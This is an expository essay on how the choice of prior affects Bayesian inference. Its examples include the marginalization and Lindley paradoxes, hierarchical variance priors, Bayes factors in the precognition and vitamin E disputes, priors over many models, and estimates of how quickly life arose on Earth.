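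Jaynes disputed the paradox for decades. He held that an improper prior is meaningful only as the limit of a sequence of proper ones, and that taking the limit carefully shows that the two statisticians started from different information. Wallstrom (2003), in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, agrees that the paradox comes from careless handling of infinity but finds the error in a different step. When an answer based on all the data depends only on z, statisticians normally conclude that z alone would give the same answer. The proof cancels a common factor from the top and bottom of a fraction, but with an improper prior that factor is infinite. Wallstrom's explanation removes the formal contradiction, but the first statistician is still 94% sure of something that would be true 75% of the time.

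Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes’ Law*, explains that Jaynes and Stone both accepted that improper priors must stand for limits, but meant different things by a limit. Jaynes fixed the data and let the prior widen, while Stone asked whether the improper prior gives a good approximation for the data one would expect under the widening prior.

In one of Stone's examples, someone measures θ with a standard error of 1 and uses the improper prior e^θ, which increases without limit. After a reading of x, her posterior is centred at x + 1. A normal prior with mean n and variance n has nearly the same shape as e^θ around zero, and more so as n grows. With n = 100, it gives a posterior mean of 0.99 after a reading of 0, very close to the improper prior's 1. But a person with that normal prior expects a reading of about 100, give or take 10, and after a reading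 of 100 her posterior mean is 100, while the improper prior gives 101. The two posteriors therefore agree only for data that a person with the normal prior is practically certain not to see.

The marginalization paradox disappears under Stone's stricter definition. The flat prior on an average and the 1/σ prior on a scale both meet this definition, which explains why they work well in simple problems. But Wallstrom concludes that the limit this definition requires doesn't seem to exist for most problems with several related unknowns, so the paradox remains a serious challenge to the idea that each state of ignorance has its own prior.

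A paradox of this kind does not necessarily cause practical problems. Berger describes a default prior for the correlation between two measurements. This prior produces the paradox, but its 95% credible intervals contain the true value in exactly 95% of repeated samples.

### A hundred means at once

Vague priors can mislead even when they are proper and every posterior exists. Charles Stein showed this in *An Example of Wide Discrepancy Between Fiducial and Confidence Intervals* (1959). Suppose someone measures 100 unknown quantities, all truly zero, once each with a standard error of 1. She gives each quantity θᵢ a flat prior, so its posterior is normal, with the measurement xᵢ as its mean and a standard deviation of 1. This causes no problem for any single quantity.

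Now she wants the sum of the squares of all 100. The posterior mean of θᵢ² is xᵢ² + 1, so

posterior mean of Σθᵢ² = Σxᵢ² + 100

The 100 measurements are pure error, and the average square of such an error is 1, so Σxᵢ² will be about 100. She adds another 100 for her uncertainty, which makes her estimate about 200. The posterior standard deviation is about 24, so the true value, zero, is about eight standard deviations below her estimate. She should have subtracted 100 instead of adding it, because the errors had already inflated Σxᵢ² by that amount.

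This happens because almost all the volume of a 100-dimensional space lies far from the centre. The volume of the region where the sum of squares is below S is proportional to S⁵⁰, so a flat prior gives sums below 200 about 10¹⁵ times as much weight as sums below 100. Bernardo stresses that a wide proper prior is no better. If each quantity has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, the estimate falls only from 200 to 197.

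His remedy is a separate default prior for the sum of squares. Another is to treat the 100 quantities as draws from a common normal distribution with an unknown standard deviation τ. The measurements should then have a variance of 1 + τ². Since their average square is about 1, the data indicate that τ is close to zero, and the estimates of all the quantities shrink. This approach, called a hierarchical model, needs a prior for τ.

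### Eight schools

Gelman (2006) examined the choice of that prior in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*. His example uses eight experiments on coaching for the SAT, an American university admission test, at eight schools. The estimated gains ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. The standard deviation of the true effects across schools is τ.

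A popular vague prior at the time was the inverse-gamma(ε, ε) distribution for τ², with ε set to around 0.001. As ε approaches zero, this becomes an improper prior on τ proportional to 1/τ, which has infinite area near τ = 0. The posterior also has infinite area there, because data on eight schools can never rule out that coaching works equally well in all of them. The limiting posterior is therefore improper, as with Haldane's prior after ten successes, and for small ε the results depend heavily on the value chosen.

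Gelman compared three priors that were all meant to carry little information. With a flat prior on τ, most of the posterior lay below 20 points, with a thin tail above. With an inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior on τ², the posterior was concentrated at low values and closely matched the prior, most of which lies between 0.5 and 5 points. With an inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior on τ², the posterior peaked even more sharply near zero.

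These differences change the estimates for individual schools. The school with the estimated gain of 28 points had a standard error of 15. If τ is 1, the model gives almost no weight to that school's own result and estimates its gain at about 8 points, close to the average of all eight schools. If τ is 10, the estimate is about 14.

The flat prior on τ worked well for eight schools but not for three. When Gelman kept only the first three, the posterior had a very long tail of values too high to be believable, and with only two groups there would be no posterior at all. He switched to a half-Cauchy prior, with density proportional to

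1/[1 + (τ/25)²]

for positive τ. This is nearly level for small values and falls off gently, with half its weight above 25 points and 16% above 100. It removed most of the implausible tail and hardly changed the rest.

Critics and defenders of default priors largely agree on this question. Berger recommends a prior for τ² proportional to 1/τ, which is the same as a flat prior on τ. Polson and Scott argue in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (2012) that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma wherever a default has to be proper. Gelman later came to prefer lighter tails. In his blog post *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), he favours a half-normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which makes sense only if the analyst has first scaled the data so that 1 is a substantial amount.

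### Saying a little on purpose

The half-Cauchy prior for the three schools is weakly informative, which Gelman defines as a proper prior that deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. It gives a 16% chance that τ exceeds 100 points, although he considered 100 a realistic upper limit. He wanted only to keep the posterior away from absurd values.

For a probability, a normal prior on the log-odds, centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, works similarly. It puts 86% of its weight between 10% and 90%, and only 0.2% below 1% or above 99%. But no such prior suits every problem. If all ten patients survive an operation, the posterior mean risk of death is about 11%, which is far too high for a routine operation. An analyst who knows the operation is routine should centre the prior on a lower risk.

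In 2017 Daniel Simpson and colleagues proposed a more systematic method, which penalizes complexity. The analyst chooses a simple base model, such as one in which coaching works equally well everywhere, and measures how far each richer model's predictions are from those of the base. She then puts an exponential prior on that distance, so the density falls by the same proportion with each equal step away from the base. For variation between groups, the distance is proportional to τ, so the prior on τ is also exponential. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that τ exceeds 30 points, the prior's mean is 30/log 20, or about 10 points.

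Measuring distance by predictions avoids some mistakes. To allow for outliers, analysts often use Student's t distribution, which has heavy tails when a parameter called the degrees of freedom is small and is almost indistinguishable from a normal curve when it is above about 30. Simpson notes that some people give this parameter a wide flat prior. A flat prior from 0 to 1,000 puts 97% of its weight on near-normal curves, so it almost rules out the outliers the analyst wanted to allow for. The method still requires judgement, because somebody has to choose the base model and the 5% limit. An analyst who set that limit at 100 points would get a prior with a mean of 33.

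Gelman, Simpson and Michael Betancourt argued in the same year that judging a prior often requires knowing the likelihood. The normal prior on the log-odds with a standard deviation of 10 dominated the result for ten patients, but it would have been harmless if 300 of 1,000 patients had died. Likewise, the flat prior on τ was reasonable for eight schools but too weak for three. They therefore recommended prior predictive checks.

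As with the stopping rule, a subjective Bayesian may object that a belief should not depend on the researcher's plans. The belief itself should not, but nobody writes down a complete belief about every parameter. The amount an analyst needs to write down depends on what the data will leave uncertain.

Gelman treats any vague or weakly informative prior as provisional, to be revised if the posterior makes no sense. But Berger calls adjusting a prior until the answer "looks nice" perhaps the most questionable of all informal practices, because the data then influence the prior as well as the likelihood. An analyst can avoid most of this problem by running the prior predictive check before seeing any results.

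## Why does testing a hypothesis depend so much on the prior?

When researchers estimate a quantity, enough data will usually make the exact prior unimportant. But they often want to know whether there is any effect at all. The result of testing "no effect" against "some effect" depends on how widely the prior spreads probability over the possible effect sizes, and a larger sample does not remove this dependence.

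The null hypothesis, "no effect", is that the effect θ is exactly zero, so it gives the data a definite probability. "Some effect" is a composite hypothesis because it covers many values of θ. Its marginal likelihood is therefore the average probability of the data over those values, weighted by the prior. A wide prior lowers this average by putting most of its weight on values that make the data improbable.

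### The Bayes factor for a normal mean

Suppose a drug changes the blood pressure of n patients by ȳ units on average, and individual changes have a known standard deviation s. Let z be the distance of ȳ from zero in standard errors, or ȳ√n/s. If the drug does nothing, ȳ is normal with mean 0 and variance s²/n. If it has some effect, and the prior for that effect is normal with mean 0 and variance τ², then ȳ is still normal with mean 0, but its variance is τ² + s²/n. Dividing the first density by the second gives the Bayes factor for no effect:

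B = √(1 + k) × exp[−(z²/2) × k/(1 + k)], where k = nτ²/s²

Here k is the number of patients divided by the prior sample size. For the doctor in earlier examples, with s = 20 and τ = 5, the prior counts as 16 patients. In the table, the result is always 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the drug does nothing.

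| k | Patients | Average change | Bayes factor for no effect | Probability of no effect, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9.8 units | 0.54 | 35% |
| 100 | 1,600 | 0.98 units | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 0.098 units | 14.7 | 94% |

The Bayes factor slightly favors an effect in the first row and strongly favors no effect in the last, even though all three results are equally significant evidence of an effect by the usual standard.

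### Lindley's paradox and Bartlett's point

Lindley called this conflict a paradox in 1957. For any p-value, however small, a result with that p-value favors the hypothesis of no effect if the sample is large enough. With the doctor's prior, this happens beyond about 130,000 patients for a result three standard errors from zero (a p-value of 0.003). Jeffreys had noticed the discrepancy in the 1930s, but *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) reports that he expected it to matter only rarely.

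The two methods calculate different things, so they do not contradict each other. An average change of 0.098 units in 160,000 patients would be surprising if the drug did nothing, but even more surprising under the doctor's alternative, which gives only a 3% probability to effects smaller than 0.2 units. The p-value does not depend on how probable the result was under the alternative.

*A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) attributes the paradox to a threshold that rises with the logarithm of the sample size, not to a defect in either method. The Bayes factor is neutral when the result lies 1.2 standard errors from zero if k is 1, 2.2 if k is 100, and 3.0 if k is 10,000. Because the threshold rises, the Bayesian's error rate when there is no effect falls towards zero as data accumulate, whereas someone who always rejects "no effect" at 1.96 standard errors will be wrong 5% of the time,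 however much data she collects. The threshold also rises slowly enough for real effects to pass it. With 160,000 patients, a true effect of 1 unit would lie about 20 standard errors from zero, and both methods would detect it.

Lindley had used a prior that was flat over an interval, but he left the length of the interval out of his formula. Maurice Bartlett, another British statistician, pointed this out the same year. When k is large, the Bayes factor for no effect is approximately

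B ≈ (τ√n/s) × exp(−z²/2)

so doubling the prior's standard deviation doubles it, at any large sample size. Suppose the doctor has only the 16 patients whose average change was 9.8 units. With a prior standard deviation of 5 units, the Bayes factor for no effect is 0.54. With 50 units it is 1.5, and with 500 units it is 14.7, the same figures as in the table. As Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, put it, an infinitely wide prior always selects no effect, whatever the data.

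An analyst who chooses a very wide prior to be neutral makes an effect almost impossible to find. An improper flat prior also causes trouble, because its height is an arbitrary constant. When one estimates θ, this constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem. When one tests whether θ equals an exact value, the constant appears in only one of the two marginal likelihoods, so the analyst can get any Bayes factor she likes by changing it. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) gives this as a further reason to ban improper priors from such tests.

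Penalizing a hypothesis for a wide prior is partly fair. A hypothesis that allowed for changes of 500 units deserves less credit for a change of 9.8 than one that predicted about 10. But the penalty is only as reasonable as the prior, and reasonable people can choose different widths. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (Lovric, 2025) gives an example with 50 observations and a result two standard errors from zero. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.8 times that of a single observation, the Bayes factor for no effect is 0.83, and if it is 1.5 times, the Bayes factor is 1.47. Lovric calls these opposite conclusions, but starting from even odds, the probabilities of no effect are 45% and 59%, and few people would conclude anything from either. The choice of prior matters more in his example with 5,000 observations and a result 1.96 standard errors from zero. As the prior's standard deviation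 increases from 0.05 to 2, the Bayes factor for no effect rises from 0.62 to 20.7, and the probability of no effect rises from 38% to 95%.

### A limit on the evidence against no effect

People who cannot agree on a prior can still agree on an upper limit to the evidence against no effect. The Bayes factor against no effect is largest when the alternative's prior puts all its probability on exactly the effect observed. It is then exp(z²/2), where z is the observed effect divided by its standard error. Edwards, Lindman and Savage used bounds of this kind in 1963. At z = 1.96 the limit is 6.8 to 1, so someone who starts with even odds must still assign a probability of at least 13% to there being no effect.

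Nobody could honestly hold the prior that reaches this limit, because they would have to know the result in advance. Among normal priors centred on zero, the one most favourable to an effect has k = z² − 1 and gives only 2.1 to 1. A p-value of 0.05 is therefore much weaker evidence than many readers assume. The overall limit rises quickly with more extreme results, to 90 to 1 at three standard errors and about 270,000 to 1 at five, the level that particle physicists require for a discovery. Evidence for no effect has no such limit, because a wide enough prior can make it arbitrarily strong.

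### Can people feel the future?

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with more than a thousand participants, on whether future events can affect present behavior. In the first, 100 people guessed which side of a screen a picture would appear on. For erotic pictures they were right 53.1% of the time, with a p-value of 0.01. Bem reported significant results in eight of the nine experiments.

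In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues reanalysed the ten main tests. Their default prior on the effect size (the effect divided by the standard deviation between people) was a Cauchy curve with half its probability between −1 and 1. One test gave substantial evidence for precognition, with a Bayes factor of about 6. Three gave substantial evidence against it, with factors from 3 to 8, and the other six were close to neutral.

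Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, replied that this prior was wildly unrealistic. It gave a 57% probability to effects of 0.8 or more and a 6% probability to effects above 10, although effects in psychology are typically 0.2 to 0.3. They chose a normal prior with 90% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, and multiplied the Bayes factors from the nine experiments.

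| Prior on the effect size, if precognition is real | Probability of an effect of 0.8 or more | Combined Bayes factor for precognition |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, half within 1 of zero | 57% | 0.632 |
| Cauchy, 90% within 0.5 of zero | 6% | 1,964 |
| Normal, 90% within 0.5 of zero | 1% | 13,669 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 20,000 because the narrower prior raised the Bayes factor about threefold in a typical experiment, and multiplying the nine results compounded that increase. Multiplying also treats the nine effects as unrelated draws from the prior, which penalizes the wide prior for its width nine times. If all the experiments had measured one effect of the same size, the combined result would be 6.66 standard errors from zero. By a rough calculation, even the wide prior would then favor precognition by about 100 million to 1. Wagenmakers and his coauthors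 had judged each experiment separately and had doubts about combining them.

Bem's side has the better argument about the choice of width. If precognition exists, it must be weak, because strong precognition would have been obvious long ago. Wagenmakers and colleagues make a related point when they calculate that a gambler who guessed right 53.1% of the time could ruin the casinos. They use it to explain why they give precognition an extremely low prior probability, with 10⁻²⁰ as an illustration. A Bayes factor of 13,669 would raise that only to about 10⁻¹⁶. Although the two sides disagreed about what the data showed, neither analysis would have changed a firm skeptic's mind.

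The stronger objection to the experiments concerns the likelihood. Bem's first experiment used five kinds of pictures, and only the erotic ones gave a positive result. If he would have reported whichever kind succeeded, an impressive result was much more probable by chance than the calculations assume, and every Bayes factor in the table is too high. The blog Replication Index later examined the data files that Bem shared in 2015. It reported an unexplained decline in the effect and noted that Bem had combined two smaller experiments into one of the published ones without saying so.

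### Vitamin E and the weight on zero

The other dispute was about the probability of no effect rather than the spread of the alternatives. *Vitamin E, Mortality, and the Bayesian Gloss* (Rafi, 2018) describes a 2009 analysis in which Berry, Wathen and Newell combined 22 clinical trials of vitamin E supplements. They compared four models of how the dose affects the risk of death: no effect, a straight line, a quadratic curve, and a curve made of two joined pieces. They gave each model a starting probability of 25%. The model with no effect ended with 94%, and they concluded that vitamin E was unlikely to affect mortality at any dose.

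The epidemiologist Sander Greenland objected that nothing justified putting a lump of prior probability on an effect of exactly zero. Researchers had run the trials because other evidence suggested a benefit. By definition, a vitamin helps people who lack it, and any substance is toxic at some dose. Greenland said his own analysis confirmed that the lump had exaggerated the case for no effect.

"No effect" went from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of about 16 to 1, so the data favored it over the other three models together by a factor of about 47. Someone who gave it a prior probability of 1% would have ended at 32% instead of about 94%. The factor of 47 depends on how widely the other models spread their effects. The benefits and harms might still nearly cancel in the people who took part, so the trials could support a claim that the average effect was too small to detect, which is weaker than a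 claim of no effect at any dose.

### Default Bayes factors

One response to these problems is to fix the width by convention. Jeffreys used a Cauchy prior on the effect size, partly because a normal prior can limit the Bayes factor however clear the data are. Suppose a person takes three readings, does not know their standard deviation s, and uses the usual 1/s prior for it. If her prior for the effect is normal with standard deviation s, the Bayes factor against no effect can never exceed 4, even if the readings are 9.99, 10.00 and 10.01. The Cauchy prior's heavy tails remove this limit. Consonni and colleagues list the absence of such a limit among seven criteria that Susie Bayarri and others proposed in 2012 for default priors in tests. Another is that the smallest possible sample should not favor either hypothesis. For ordinary regression models, Bayarri's group found a prior that meets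 all seven.

The criteria don't make the choice of scale obvious. Popular software now defaults to a Cauchy prior with half its probability within 0.707 of zero, where the older default had half within 1. For the 50 observations in Lovric's first example, the Bayes factor in favor of no effect is 1.00 with the newer default and about 1.3 with the older one. Lovric quotes the statistician Christian Robert, who thinks the choice involves "arbitrariness to a rather high degree."

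Another approach uses a small part of the data to set the prior's width. In 1996 Berger and Luis Pericchi introduced the intrinsic Bayes factor. The analyst starts with an improper prior, updates it on the smallest subset of the data that gives a proper posterior, and uses that posterior as the prior for testing the rest. The first update cancels the improper prior's arbitrary constant. The analyst then repeats the process for every subset of that size and averages the results, which can take a lot of computing.

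Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor, from 1995, avoids the subsets by using a fraction b of the whole likelihood, which means raising it to the power b. The remaining 1 − b is for the test. For a normal mean with a flat prior, the Bayes factor for no effect is

(1/√b) × exp[−(1 − b) × z²/2]

If b is 1/n, the fraction carries as much information as one observation. With 100 observations and a result at 1.96 standard errors, the formula gives 1.49. A normal prior with that much information has k = n = 100 and gives 1.50. Berger and Pericchi argued that any such method should correspond, at least approximately, to using a sensible proper prior, as the fractional factor does here.

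These defaults prevent an analyst from widening the prior without limit, but Lindley's paradox remains. With 10,000 observations, a prior with as much information as one observation still gives a Bayes factor of 14.7 to 1 in favor of no effect. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) proposes a prior that gives equal probability to effects from 0.01 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 1, and so on between two limits. As the sample grows, the Bayes factor for a result at a fixed number of standard errors stays nearly constant until the estimated effect approaches the lower limit. This delays the paradox, but the analyst has to choose the limits.

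### Reporting a range of priors

Analysts can also show how the Bayes factor changes with the prior. Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively* does this for an experiment by nine-year-old Emily Rosa on therapeutic touch, whose practitioners say they can feel a human energy field. The practitioners put their hands through a screen and guessed which hand Emily was holding her own over. They were right in 70 of 150 trials.

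The Bayes factor for pure guessing is 7.1 against a flat prior on the chance of success, 5.0 against a prior that expects slightly better than chance, and 26.2 against one that expects about 75% success. All three favor guessing, so the choice among these priors doesn't change the conclusion. The Bayes factors for Bem's combined results, however, range from 0.632 to 13,669 depending on the prior. To interpret them, a reader has to decide how large an effect precognition would have.

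A range of results is only as informative as the set of priors used to produce it. Wagenmakers and colleagues checked other priors and called their conclusion robust, but Bem and colleagues complained that those priors were all wide Cauchy curves. Aczel, Hoekstra and colleagues (2020), in *Discussion points for Bayesian inference*, suggest including both a skeptic's prior and a believer's prior, which makes it harder to leave out the other side's opinion. For complex models, each new prior can also require a long computation, a problem that *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) addresses.

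### Refusing the point null

Many statisticians think the mistake is to give a single value its own probability. If the doctor puts no lump of probability on zero, she can ask whether the drug raises or lowers blood pressure. If her prior is normal and centred on zero, and blood pressure falls by an average of 1.96 standard errors, the probability that the drug lowers blood pressure is 92% when k is 1, 97.4% when k is 100, and 97.5% when k is 10,000. The paradox disappears because widening the prior hardly changes the answer.

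Alternatively, she can test whether the effect is small enough to ignore, say less than 0.5 units either way. Her prior gives this a probability of 8%. After 160,000 patients with an average change of 0.098 units, the probability is practically 100%. Neither the significance test nor the Bayes factor gave this answer, which is probably the one a doctor needs. However, replacing the point with an interval makes little difference if the interval is much narrower than the standard error and the prior still puts a lump of probability on it.

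Whether it is believable that an effect is exactly zero depends on the subject. According to Cousins, the statistician Joseph Kadane searched for about fifteen years for a null hypothesis he could seriously believe, and found only one, in a test of an astrologer. Cousins replies that physicists believe many of their null hypotheses. For example, they give most of their credence to the hypothesis that the photon's mass is exactly zero. Most scientists also think the effect of precognition is zero and not just small. The same is not true of vitamin E, so Greenland's objection is stronger than a similar objection to testing Bem's claim would be.

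Bernardo rejects putting a lump of prior probability on zero for a different reason. If the true effect is tiny but a few standard errors from zero, the test tends to favor zero, and the researcher cannot know when this is happening. He instead measures how much information one would lose by acting as if the effect were zero, and averages that loss over a reference posterior. This lets him use improper priors, but someone still has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

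### Priors over many models

A test has two hypotheses, but a study of childhood obesity with 47 possible causes has 2⁴⁷, or about 141 trillion, possible models, since each model can include or leave out each cause. Each model needs a prior probability, and for many years analysts gave them all the same one. This amounts to giving each variable an independent 50% chance of mattering. Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026) point out in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* that, in a study of a million genes, this prior gives a probability of about 95% that between 499,000 and 501,000 of them affect the disease being studied.

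Jeffreys suggested giving each model size the same probability and dividing it equally among the models of that size. In a study of 4,088 genes, only one gene stood out under his prior, with a 97% posterior probability of mattering, while 97% of the genes had a probability below 0.5%. When every model had the same prior probability instead, most genes stayed near their prior probability of 50%.

Jeffreys' prior failed in the obesity study, where the most probable model was the one with all 47 variables. The prior assigns a probability of 1/48 to each model size. Only one model has 47 variables, so it gets the full 1/48, while the same probability is divided among the 52 billion models with 12 variables.

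Berger and colleagues compared eight priors on eight criteria, and none met them all. Three of the criteria are incompatible for any prior that depends only on a model's size. The first requires each variable to have a 50% prior chance of inclusion, so models must contain half the variables on average. The second requires that no size have more total probability than the next smaller size. Together, these two criteria force every size to have the same total probability, which is Jeffreys' prior. That prior violates the third criterion, which requires that no individual model have more probability than a smaller one. With 47 variables, Jeffreys' prior gives the full model 47 times as much probability as any model with 46 variables.

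The prior that came closest met seven criteria. It assumes that all variables have the same unknown chance of inclusion, which is equally likely to be any value from zero to just over one half. Its drawback is that it gives almost no prior probability to very large models, which in the obesity study are those with more than 34 variables. Berger and colleagues recommend it to people who accept this drawback.

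For people who don't, they suggest other priors, including one in which models with d variables have a total probability proportional to 1/(1 + d). They prefer this prior when a study includes many doubtful variables, though in the obesity study it also selected all 47. The list of variables with a posterior probability above 50% was more stable, with 14 to 16 variables under seven of the eight priors and 10 under the other.

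## When data are weak, does the prior decide? The case of life's early start on Earth

The Earth had liquid water by about 4.4 billion years ago, and life appeared within the next few hundred million years. This early start suggests that life arises easily on planets like this one. But intelligent beings may take billions of years to evolve, so they can exist only on planets where life began early enough to leave them that time. They could therefore find that life began early on their own planet even if the origin of life (abiogenesis) were extremely rare.

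In *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis*, Lineweaver and Davis defended their earlier estimate that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets, with 95% confidence. They accepted that the estimate would fail if observers could evolve only where life started rapidly, but argued that life only had to start not too recently. Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, traced the 13% to a prior that Lineweaver and Davis had used without noticing. That prior was flat on the probability that life arises in a fixed period, so it gave probabilities below 2% the same weight as those from 49% to 51%, and almost no weight to a chance of one in a million.

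### A constant rate of origin

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, treat the origin of life as a random event with a constant rate, λ, per billion years. The probability that life arises within a time t after a planet becomes habitable is then 1 − exp(−λt). Let Δt₁ be the time from habitability to the oldest evidence of life. Let Δt₂ be the longest that life could have taken to arise and still left enough time for intelligent beings to evolve by now. Everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where life arose within Δt₂, so the likelihood is

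P(data | λ) = [1 − exp(−λΔt₁)] / [1 − exp(−λΔt₂)]

At very high rates, the numerator and denominator are both close to 1, so the likelihood is too. At very low rates, the likelihood is close to Δt₁/Δt₂, because a single rare event is equally likely to happen at any moment in the allowed period. The data therefore favor very high rates over very low ones by a Bayes factor of Δt₂/Δt₁. But because the likelihood is flat at both ends, they cannot distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a trillion.

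With the dates that Spiegel and Turner call optimistic, Δt₁ is 0.2 billion years and Δt₂ is 3 billion, so the Bayes factor is 15. This result depends heavily on how long intelligence takes to evolve. If that takes at least 3.1 billion years and the oldest trustworthy evidence of life is 3.2 billion years old, then life had 0.9 billion years in which to arise and may have taken 0.8 billion. The Bayes factor is then only 1.1.

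### Three priors

Spiegel and Turner tried three priors, one uniform in the rate, one in its logarithm, and one in its inverse, which is the average waiting time for life. They allowed rates up to 1,000 per billion years. The table gives the probability of a rate below 1 per billion years, calculated from their likelihood with the optimistic dates.

| Prior is uniform in | Lowest rate allowed | Probability before the data | Probability after the data |
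|---|---|---|---|
| The rate | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| The logarithm of the rate | 10⁻³ | 50% | 9% |
| The logarithm of the rate | 10⁻¹¹ | 79% | 24% |
| The logarithm of the rate | 10⁻²² | 88% | 38% |
| The inverse of the rate | 10⁻³ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The prior uniform in the rate starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the rate is above 1, because 99.9% of the range lies there. The prior uniform in the inverse of the rate starts with the same odds that the rate is below 1. The likelihood varies by at most a factor of 15, so it cannot reverse either set of odds. These priors conflict in the same way as priors uniform in the length and the area of a square, but here the difference is large enough that the choice of prior decides the answer.

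The logarithmic prior gives equal probability to each power of ten, and Spiegel and Turner prefer it because it represents not knowing even the rate's order of magnitude. With a lowest rate of 10⁻³, they report that the probability of a rate below 1 falls from 50% to 12%. Integrating their formula with the stated dates gives 9%, the figure in the table. With either figure, the data change the conclusion substantially.

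A rate below 1 does not necessarily mean that life is rare, however. At a rate of 1, life would arise on 95% of suitable planets within 3 billion years. Pessimists have much lower rates in mind, such as 10⁻¹¹, or roughly one origin of life in our galaxy. If the prior extends down to 10⁻²², or about one origin in the observable universe, the data lower the probability of a rate below 10⁻¹¹ only from 44% to 18%. Nobody knows where the lower limit should be, and the data don't help, because the likelihood is flat at such low rates. As Brewer had pointed out, the posterior is improper if there is no lower limit.

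### Kipping's minimum Bayes factor

In *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, Kipping (2020) looked for a prior without an arbitrary limit. He imagined rerunning the Earth's history many times and put the prior on the fraction of runs in which life arises. Jeffreys' rule for a yes-or-no outcome gives this fraction a Beta(½, ½) prior, which allows life to arise at any rate from zero to infinity.

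This prior strongly disfavors very rare life. It gives rates below 10⁻¹¹ a probability of about 1 in 200,000, compared with 44% under the widest logarithmic prior. The result of Jeffreys' rule also depends on which experiment one imagines. If the rule is applied to the waiting time for life instead of to whether life arises, it gives a prior proportional to 1/λ, which is the logarithmic prior.

Kipping's more influential result avoids a prior on the rate by comparing only two extreme hypotheses, that life arises very fast and that it arises very slowly. He also treats the time intelligence takes to evolve as unknown, whereas Spiegel and Turner assumed a value. Both life and intelligence must appear within the Earth's habitable period, T. He puts T at 5.3 billion years, with 4.4 billion already past and 0.9 billion left before the brightening Sun ends plant life.

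Suppose that life and intelligence both arise slowly. Then all pairs of waiting times that fit into T are equally probable. An early start for life leaves more room for intelligence, so the probability that life begins within a short time t is about 2t/T, twice what it would be if intelligence needed no time. If life arises very fast, that probability is practically 1. The date at which intelligence appeared is about equally probable in both cases, so the Bayes factor for fast over slow is

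T/(2t)

Kipping calls this a minimum because the factor is larger if intelligence arises more quickly. The oldest undisputed microfossils, about 3.465 billion years old, give a factor of 2.8 (by a slightly different formula, because t is longer). Disputed traces of carbon in 4.1-billion-year-old crystals give 8.7.

The figure is the lowest for any possible rate of intelligence, but some opinions about the rate of life would give a lower one. "Fast" means so fast that life is certain to have arisen by the date of the evidence, and more moderate rates get less support. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, had noted that an earlier date for life can add almost nothing if the highest rate a person considers possible is low. In Spiegel and Turner's model, someone who is sure that the rate is at most 1 per billion years cannot get a Bayes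 factor above 3.2 over very low rates, however early life began.

### A new date for the last common ancestor

All living cells descend from the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), and life must have begun before it. In *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024) estimated that LUCA lived 4.2 billion years ago, with a 95% interval from 4.09 to 4.33 billion. They compared genes that had duplicated by LUCA's time and used fossils and chemical traces of known age to convert the genetic differences into years.

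Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, put this date into the same formula. With t at about 0.2 billion years, the Bayes factor is 13, above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. He found that it stays above 10 however long the habitable period is, and even if an unknown civilization existed 350 million years ago.

Those checks keep LUCA's age fixed at 4.2 billion years, the least certain number in the calculation. Because t is a small difference between two large ages, a modest error in either age changes t a lot. The Bayes factor is 8.4 at one end of Moody and colleagues' interval for LUCA's age and 36 at the other. Kipping gives a 68% interval of about 10 to 18 for the Bayes factor and warns that further scrutiny may overturn the date.

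The estimate of LUCA's age is also a posterior. Moody and colleagues gave it a prior with soft limits at 2.95 billion years ago and 4.51 billion years ago, when the Moon-forming impact would have sterilized the Earth. Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*, found that standard methods overestimate the ages of some very old proteins, because early life probably built proteins from fewer kinds of amino acids. Two of the five gene pairs used to date LUCA belong to the family they studied. Moody and colleagues got compatible dates when they left out each gene in turn, but other ancient proteins may share the problem. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us*, urges similar caution about the geological record, because non-biological processes can affect the chemical signals that researchers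 attribute to early life.

### A different likelihood

In October 2026, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derived a likelihood from the full evidence of a particular observer, including the fact that the observer exists. For N habitable planets, each habitable for a time T, and life that arose on the Earth at time t, it is

[1 − exp(−NλT)] × λ exp(−λt) / [1 − exp(−λT)]

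The first factor is the probability that life arises on at least one of the planets. It is close to 1 unless the rate is so low that the whole universe would probably be lifeless. With a million planets that are each habitable for 10 billion years, this probability drops below one half only at rates under about 7 × 10⁻⁸ per planet per billion years, and the true number of planets may be much larger. The rest of the formula is the probability density of a start at exactly t, given that life arises within T. Spiegel and Turner, as well as Kipping, had used the probability of a start before the oldest evidence. With an exact date, extremely high rates lose support because life would have begun even sooner at those rates.

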